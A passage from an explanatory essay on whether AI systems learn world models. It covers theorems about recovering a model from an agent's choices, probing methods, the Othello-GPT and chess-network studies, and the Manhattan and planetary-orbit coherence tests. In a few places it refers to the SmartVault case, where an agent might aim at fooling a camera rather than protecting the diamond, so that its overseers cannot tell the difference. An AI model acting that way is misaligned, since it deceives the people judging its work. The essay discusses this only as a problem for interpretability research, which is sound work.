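Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 500. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because deeper goals can't reveal what an agent hasn't learned. The procedure worked even though every agent failed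 completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption.

However, these agents already had explicit transition models, which they learned from the random steps and used to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour alone if the agent has one. It is not evidence that agents trained without a model develop one.

### Agents with simpler goals

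The second theorem in the 2025 paper shows that a myopic agent, which has to reach a target state in the very next step, reveals almost nothing about its environment. Even if the agent is optimal, its choices place no limit on any individual transition probability. If it pushes a door instead of kicking it, we learn that pushing works at least as well, but both might work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

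A single long-term goal reveals more, though still not much. Suppose an agent maximises a reward that depends on the state, and picks one action for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ possible policies, so learning which one is optimal gives an observer at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The observer gains exactly this much, for the usual ways of adding up reward over time, if they start out treating all transition probabilities as equally likely. But a full transition model of that environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that is very good at one thing may therefore reveal only a tiny part of how its world works, and the strong conclusion of the 2025 theorem depends on the range of goals.

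That range can be smaller than the definition suggests. Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that choices between two sequences are enough. For example, the robot might choose between getting through the door once and failing to open it ten times in a row. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it should choose the single success when p is greater than (1 − p)¹⁰. Varying the numbers of successes and failures and observing the robot's choices narrows down p.

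An agent that can pursue every such goal may still lack a causal model. Suppose the environment's state includes the air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle. A transition model gives the probability of each combination of pressure and needle position tomorrow after any action today, but it may not show whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure within the same day. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes to an environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in it.

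### Recoverable and represented

These theorems all concern what an observer can work out from an agent's choices. They don't show that the agent has a model inside it and consults the model when it acts. The robot could have a list that reads "red for k up to 11, green from 12". Anyone can work out from the list that the door opens about half the time, but the list doesn't contain that number and the robot never calculates it. For the environment with 20 states, the first actions that the observer needs would fit in a table of 50,000 entries (2,000 possible transitions with 25 values of k each).

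A table for all deep goals would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows faster than exponentially with depth. But as with Block's machine, ruling out a table doesn't rule out a large collection of heuristics.

*An Illustrated Summary* makes a similar objection to the 2024 theorem. The theorem establishes only a fact about the agent's behaviour, whereas a world model in the structural sense is a part of the agent that it uses to think. The post compares this to a classic result in decision theory, which derives a utility function from a person's choices between bets if the choices are consistent enough. That result doesn't imply that the person has the function in their head. The recovered model also depends on which variables the observer asks about. We could question the same doctor about salt and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, and recover two different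 causal models, and neither need match how the doctor thinks.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that it updates as new input arrives. The theorem needs hardly any assumptions, but the beliefs may be trivial, and Virgo and colleagues regard them as belonging to the observer as much as to the agent.

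Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or whether it plans with it. Other researchers have found planning inside game-playing networks, but they had to examine the networks to find it. Richens and colleagues argue, correctly, that the information must be somewhere in a network's activations, because the activations determine its actions. This supports the claim that a competent agent has captured the process behind its data, but it doesn't show what form the information takes.

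Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour could still be useful for safety, because it works without access to the network's internals. But it requires an agent that is competent at goals about the real state of the world. In the SmartVault, the observer would have to ask for "the diamond is in the vault" and know that the agent pursued this rather than "the camera shows a diamond", which is the difference people couldn't check in the first place.

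### From goals to models

The theorems show that a model can be recovered from an agent that achieves goals. They give no reason to think that a system with a model will have goals. Richens and colleagues describe their result as one of three related inferences. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and behaviour, and their own method infers a model from behaviour and a goal. Each inference requires two of the three to get the third, so a model alone determines neither a goal nor a way of behaving.

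In the opposite direction, Richens and Everitt prove that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any score that depends on the model's variables. Something still has to supply the score and work out the decisions. This is a reason to take a predictor's world model seriously even if the predictor has no aims, because a developer could add a goal and a search procedure without teaching the system how the world works.

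### Where a next-token predictor fits

A next-token predictor is trivially a model of its token stream, since it outputs the probabilities that an observer would want to recover. The result about myopic agents doesn't count against this, even though a predictor also looks only one step ahead. A myopic agent only has to pick the best action, whereas log loss rewards a predictor for getting the probabilities right. It is harder to establish whether the predictor also models the world that the text is about.

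Text is a partial observation of the world, so work on partly observed environments is relevant here. Cifuentes proves that a version of the 2025 theorem holds for agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided their failure rate is below one half. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot in total darkness can wander at random until it has pushed the door 25 times, but to choose the right light at the start, it must still know how often the door opens. It needs this knowledge because the goal is about the door. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were only about what the robot observes, the robot could act optimally in the dark without knowing anything about the world.

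*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) considers agents that see only part of their environment but whose episodes restart, so that an observer can recreate a situation and question the agent again. It proves that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must implicitly encode a model of how its observations change. Accepting recreated situations that are only close to the original adds a small error but greatly reduces the number of trials. A language model's observations are tokens, so it already has a model of how they change.

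The 2024 theorem offers more because it covers prediction tasks and recovers everything that influences the score. A language model's score depends on the text, which depends on the weather, what the writer noticed about it, and what the writer wanted readers to believe. If a predictor kept its regret low whenever someone changed any of these things, an observer could recover from its predictions how each of them, including the writer's aims, affects the text. Pretraining doesn't test this directly, since nobody jams a barometer or bribes a reviewer to see whether the network's predictions adjust. Predicting reports of such events tests a small part of it, but the network must still predict what people write about them. Where writers are usually wrong about the weather, an accurate predictor will repeat their mistake.

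## Probing studies: board positions and maps inside trained models

The theorems about predictors and agents establish what information a system must have, but not how a network stores it. To find out, researchers read properties from a network's activations using probes, like those that recovered belief states. They have found board positions in networks that learned only from lists of moves, and coordinates in ordinary language models. Most of these results support only the weakest grade, a state representation, although people often cite them as proof that prediction produces world models.

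### How a probe works

Suppose a network has learned to predict records of noughts and crosses, and we want to know whether it represents what is in the centre square. We run it on thousands of games, record its activations after each move, and label each recording "X", "O" or "empty" according to what the centre square contains. We then train a separate model, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations, without changing the network, and test the probe on new games. A linear probe gives each label a score by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results, then picks the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

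A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. A score of 87.8, the example in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), could be high or low. We can compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, or with the score of the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Probes on untrained networks often beat guessing, because even random weights preserve some information about the input.

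A more serious problem is that the probe may work out the board position itself instead of finding it in the activations. The moves in a game determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the position from activations that only record the moves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word is given a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo wasn't trained on these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

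| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest is nearly as good at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity means we can't tell what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but it doesn't show that the property is missing.

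*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. Belinkov reports that the same paper recommends the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. The better choice of probe seems to depend on the purpose. A simple probe is the better test for someone who hopes to read a fact about tampering from the SmartVault's predictor, because they need the information to be easy to extract.

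More recent work designs controls for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed probes trained on the shuffled labels.

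### Information that a network has and information that it uses

A probe can also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with the property. Suppose a network trained on the weather diary represents only whether the barometer's needle fell, and not the air pressure itself. A probe for low pressure would still be right on 97 per cent of days, because the needle falls only when pressure is low and stays steady on just one low-pressure day in ten.

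*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed that probes beat chance at detecting a feature missing from the activations when the activations contained a correlated feature. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the probes were. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reported that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such correlations.

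Even if the information is there, the network may not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech and grammar from a language model's activations. Removing a property that a probe could read easily did not always do much harm to the model's predictions. In another experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model became better at choosing the matching verb. So readable information doesn't always affect the output much, and we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether it does.

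*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervention. For example, they can alter the activations so that the probe outputs a different board position, then check whether the network's predictions change to match.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so you can't read who holds each square directly from the list of moves.

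In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, and represented the 60 playable squares as arbitrary tokens. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it can't have been reciting games from memory.

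They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on the untrained network. If the probe were working out the board from the moves by itself, it should have been able to do so there too. The low error of 1.7 per cent must therefore be largely due to what the trained network computes.

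To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

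The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, presumably because it still had access to information about the actual moves.

These edits are strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board. The impossible boards are especially persuasive, since the network can't have learned their legal moves from games in which they occurred. When the researchers changed the network's activations, its predictions were right for the edited board, which shows that the representation causes the predictions. The researchers didn't change the game itself, so the experiment doesn't show that Othello-GPT has a causal model that could work out the effects of a bystander turning over a disc, an event that can't be described in its 60 tokens. The test also covered only the next move, not the boards that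 would follow.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and this is enough to determine the legal moves.

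Suppose one number in the network is +1 when a square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. The value +1 then means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn, so no single weight can convert the number into "black" on every turn, but a linear probe for "mine" can read it directly. With the new labels, linear probes' accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. A probe's failure is thus poor evidence that information is absent, since researchers may have chosen the wrong description of it.

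The new description also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which produced an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc the same way produced 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

They found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this information for one disc changed the predictions roughly as it should, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit. This is the closest the Othello work comes to a transition model, because the flipped discs make up most of the difference between one board and the next. However, the probe reads only the effect of the move just played, whereas a transition model would encode the effect of every possible move.

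The internal board also doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty, since most of those squares are then legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network appears to use both the board and simpler rules.

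### A board computed by many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) investigates how Othello-GPT computes the board. One of the model's neurons implements a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern anywhere else on the board. It is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who holds B4 and C4, and later layers then have to correct it.

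The network seems to get from the board to the legal moves in a similar way. Individual neurons in three of the layers detect, almost perfectly, 75 per cent of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses only a collection of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

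Othello-GPT has both a world model and heuristics. One set of local rules computes its representation of the board, and another uses that representation to predict moves. We therefore have to ask separately what a network represents and how it computes that representation. A network that relies on heuristics may still have a world model, and finding a world model doesn't show that the network has learned the rules of the game in a compact form.

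Commenters on the post also doubted that a bag of rules differs much from an algorithm. A short program that checks for legal moves with a few loops becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If the computer did all the checks at once, they would look like unrelated rules. On this view, the important question is whether a short program could generate all the rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later analysis, describes rules that share one template, in which a certain number of discs to flip lie in a certain direction before a disc of the other colour. If the network's rules mostly fit this template, it has something close to an algorithm, written out separately for each part of the board.

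A transformer may not be able to do much better than these local rules, so they may be a reasonable solution rather than a sign of shallow learning. Updating the board move by move takes up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. It also can't start from the previous turn's finished board, because it completes that board only in a late layer, and the earlier layers of the current turn can't read it.

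Whether a network learns one general procedure or many separate rules still matters for reliability. A correct Othello program never makes an illegal move, but a network with a separate rule for each corner may have learned one of them badly. The difference may matter less for extracting information from a network, since a linear probe can decode the results of thousands of rules in the Othello network. That is encouraging for cases like the SmartVault, but the Othello researchers had the correct board for every training example, while the SmartVault's human judges would lack correct labels for the cases that fool them.

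Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello experiments to seven language models, from GPT-2 to the more recent Qwen2.5. They trained each to predict moves, then compared the models by aligning their internal representations. They report accuracies of up to 99 per cent and very similar board features across models, so the board representation isn't peculiar to one small network. But aligning representations, like probing, tests what information is present, so these results support a state representation without showing that the models use it.

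### Chess and the skill of the players

Othello-GPT's clearest results came from random games, in which nobody was trying to win. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess to train transformers with 25 and 50 million weights to predict the next character in a game's written record. The larger one made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

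A linear probe on this network identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen then removed a piece that the network was about to move from its activations, leaving the written record unchanged. The network's next moves were legal on the altered board 92 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent without the edit.

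Like the Othello edits, this result supports the view that the network uses an internal representation of the board state, but the evidence is weaker. The unedited network scored only 41 per cent mainly because it kept trying to move the missing piece. A network that just stopped moving that piece would do much better without accounting for the empty square, and 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were also legal on the original board. At least 6.6 per cent of its moves (92.0 − 85.4) must have been legal only on the altered board, for example because a queen moved onto the vacated square. So the edit did more than suppress one piece, but less than the 92 per cent figure suggests.

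Karvonen's more novel result is that a probe can also detect the players' skill. Strong and weak players often make different moves in the same position, so a predictor can lower its loss by estimating how good they are. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

He also subtracted the network's average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from its average over 2,000 games by strong players, and called the difference a skill vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations during play reduced the network's score against Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent. The drop alone might only mean that the edit damaged the network, though the network still made legal moves over 98 per cent of the time. Adding the vector raised the score slightly, to 72.3 per cent.

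The result was much clearer in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the skill vector raised the network's score from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Damaging the network would be unlikely to improve its play so much. Karvonen's explanation is that after a random opening, the network predicts the moves of bad players, since good players don't reach such positions. His probe classified 99.4 per cent of these games as low-skill.

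The chess network therefore represents a hidden fact about the agents it predicts, their skill, and this representation affects its output. Its state representation covers the players as well as the board. This is some evidence that a model of a process with agents will include facts about those agents. But skill is not a goal, since weak players want to win as much as strong ones do. A network could estimate players' skill from the quality of their moves without representing what they are trying to achieve.

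### Places and dates

Board games have exact rules and one correct position after every move, unlike the world that ordinary text describes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps and dates in Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran the names of places and other entities through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from those activations. Beckmann and Queloz report that Gurnee and Tegmark found features for latitude, longitude and particular historical periods.

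A model trained only on text can put places in roughly the right order without a map, because writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together and the spelling of a name is a good clue to its region. A network may also build a good map from these clues. Since both are possible, there is reason to test whether the model uses the coordinates, for example by changing a town's encoded location in the activations and checking what the model then writes about its climate or neighbours.

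Beckmann and Queloz report that Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. This shows that the feature influences what the model writes, but representing the bridge is much less than representing the state of the city around it. Balcells and colleagues' 2026 experiments on belief states, which also included edits, came closer to showing that current models track a changing state, but they used artificial sequences of letters.

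Even an accurate map that the model uses would be only a state representation. It might place Dover and Calais correctly without encoding that a storm stops the ferries between them. Likewise, a model could represent the correct date for the invention of printing without representing what would have happened without it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell applies Andreas's scale of models to such findings and classes the place-name results as maps. She compares a language model's ability to follow who is doing what in a story to an orrery, because that ability involves tracking some change. But she knew of little evidence that language models have detailed causal simulations.

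Writers who cite these studies often leave out such distinctions. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) uses the Othello, chess and Llama-2 results to argue that language models develop internal world representations far richer than predicting tokens requires. This seems wrong for Othello, because positions with different legal moves call for different predictions. An optimal predictor has to distinguish those positions, and tracking the board is a natural way to do it. Dubois also argues that every language model is a world model by definition, with the text so far as its state and adding a token as its only action. Block's lookup table would also fit that definition, so meeting it doesn't show what a network has learned about the world beyond the text.

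Probes for latitude and longitude test whether a model encodes the locations of places, but not whether it can predict the effects of a change. To test that, researchers have to change the situation and check the model's predictions, as they did in the Manhattan study by closing streets.

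## Accurate predictors that fail tests for a coherent model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan without a coherent map of its streets. Together with a 2025 study of planetary orbits, their work is the strongest evidence against inferring a world model from accurate prediction. But networks with the same next-step accuracy varied greatly in coherence, depending on their training data and what else they had to predict.

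### Two tests for hidden states

The tests in the taxi study apply to any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map or a board game. In a simple game, for example, players drop discs into column 1 or column 2, each of which holds three discs. The only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. The state is the number of discs in each column.

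The usual test for a coherent model is whether a network's predicted next moves are legal. In a game where players drop discs into two columns, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/2 passes this test until a column fills up, though it keeps no record of the board. Vafa and colleagues point out that in a similar game with seven columns and room for 1,000 discs in each, a program that always gives every column the same probability predicts only legal moves in more than 99 per cent of states.

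Their own tests come from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. It implies that if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that looks only one move ahead can miss the difference. In the small game, the opening 1, 1 puts two discs in column 1, while 1, 2 puts one disc in each column. Both columns are open in either case, but column 1 has room for two more discs only after 1, 2.

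| Test | Openings compared | What a coherent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 1, 2 and 2, 1 (same state) | Allows exactly the same continuations after both |
| Distinction | 1, 1 and 1, 2 (different states) | Allows 1, 1 only after 1, 2, and allows 2, 2, 2 only after 1, 1 |

The program that always answers 1/2 passes the compression test and completely fails the distinction test, because it allows everything after every opening. A program that treated every opening as unique would have the opposite problem. In practice, a network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent. The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of real differences that the network finds, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

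### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues generated routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and one from random routes.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
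|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time. All three networks also scored very well on the older tests, which check whether the next turn is legal and whether the current location can be read from the network's internal state. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the networks trained on shortest routes usually allowed different continuations.

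The researchers also tried to draw a map from each network's directions. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. To test whether a few errors in otherwise good directions could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

In the last test, the researchers created detours by replacing the network's turn with a random legal one, with a fixed probability at each step. (Quanta Magazine described this as closing streets.) The table shows how often the network still produced a valid route to the destination.

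| Chance of a forced turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 41 tokens. With a 1 per cent chance of a forced detour at each step, at most about a third of trips would include one, yet 31 per cent of all trips failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected trips fail.

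The network trained on random routes also had about 40 times as much training data as the one trained on shortest routes, and about 17 times as many weights. But the network trained with simulated traffic was just as large and was trained on 1.7 billion tokens, and it did no better than the smaller shortest-route network. The variety of the routes therefore seems to matter more than size.

The tests are partly unfair to networks trained on shortest routes. A perfect predictor of those routes would give almost no probability to legal turns that waste time, so it would miss many of the continuations that distinction recall counts. Its training also wouldn't determine what it should predict after a detour, because shortest routes never contain one. The theorem about causal states likewise excludes pasts with probability zero. These problems don't explain the networks' poor compression scores,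 though. The shortest way from an intersection to a destination is the same however the driver got there, so a perfect predictor should pass the compression test.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues could be true. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent ones may do much better.

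### Better training signals

Some of the incoherence in the taxi networks may have come from stopping training too early. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the same random routes for six passes through the data, instead of the original study's one. An ordinary next-token network then completed 85 per cent of trips when three-quarters of turns were forced, up from 74 per cent.

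Teoh and colleagues also tried a different objective, next-latent prediction, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if training makes both this prediction and next-token prediction perfect, each internal state must contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this for a transformer. They compared next-latent prediction with multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several future tokens at once.

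| Objective | Next turn legal | Compression | Trips completed with 75% forced turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next-latent | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

Teoh and colleagues define compression slightly differently, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. All three networks get a perfect score on the next-turn test, so it can't detect the improvement. On ordinary web text, next-latent training made prediction slightly worse, with a perplexity of 10.88 compared with 10.52, so an objective that makes a network's states more coherent doesn't necessarily lower its log loss.

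The gains are much smaller on shortest routes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained their networks for 30 passes through the data. Their ordinary network still scored only 0.11 on compression and completed 69 per cent of trips when 1 per cent of turns were forced. These figures almost match the original ones, so longer training doesn't make up for narrow data. Predicting eight tokens at once left compression at 0.11 and raised trip completion to 72 per cent. Their method, which also ties these predictions to the network's later internal states, scored 0.14 on compression and completed 73 per cent of trips.

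Multi-token prediction can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the data contain only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E. Zhong and colleagues found that a small model trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D because C and D both lead to E, even though neither route contains that link. In the taxi networks, predicting eight tokens lowered distinction precision from 0.36 to 0.29.

The network's design also affects how well it generalises. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on random sequences of actions, with labels for actions that were impossible at that point. They extracted explicit rules from some of these networks, and standard planning programs used those rules to reach new goals from new starting points. A transformer whose attention favoured the most recent relevant action generalised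 well, but versions with standard attention failed on long sequences. The labels for impossible actions make this problem easier than learning from ordinary text, which seldom lists what can't happen.

### Kepler without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network has learned a world model by training it on a few examples of a new task. The network has to generalize from those examples to the rest of the task, and its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should generalize in ways that fit that model.

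One of their examples is a walker on a row of five squares that can step left, step right or stay put. Starting from square 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences, and repeat this with many labellings. The inductive-bias probe measures whether the network gives the same answer to sequences that end on the same square, and whether it tends to give different answers for different squares. Both measures run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer and a type of recurrent network had both predicted legal moves every time, but the transformer scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, while the recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92.

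In their main experiment, they simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Like Kepler, who described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the model could predict how planets move. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them.

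The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law its predictions implied. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different, nonsensical law, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) or F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

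The test on thousands of systems has a problem, because calculating the force on a planet requires the planet's mass, and its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. Light and heavy planets follow practically the same path around a star, so a perfect predictor of orbits wouldn't need to represent the planet's mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Two other results avoid the problem. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the calculation. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits reveal how the masses compare, and got the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

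The network is thus a modern counterexample to the claim, which Hempel left open, that predictions explain. It predicts orbits very accurately, but what it learned doesn't help it work out the force that produces them.

Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to the large language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other values without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, though textbooks in the models' training data state Newton's law many times. This suggests that a model can describe a law without recognising where it applies. But the test covered only five solar systems, the models dated from 2025, and writing out hundreds of values is laborious, so the results are weak evidence about language models in general.

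### When the less explanatory model predicts better

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, attributes the failure on orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's tokens with an R² of only 0.86, and a network that can't measure distances accurately can't compute a force that depends on distance.

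Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the positions instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions the network received. With 100, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

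Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. If it kept moving in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull moves it 0.040 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is where a circular orbit would take it. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long track, so it has to compute something like this pull.

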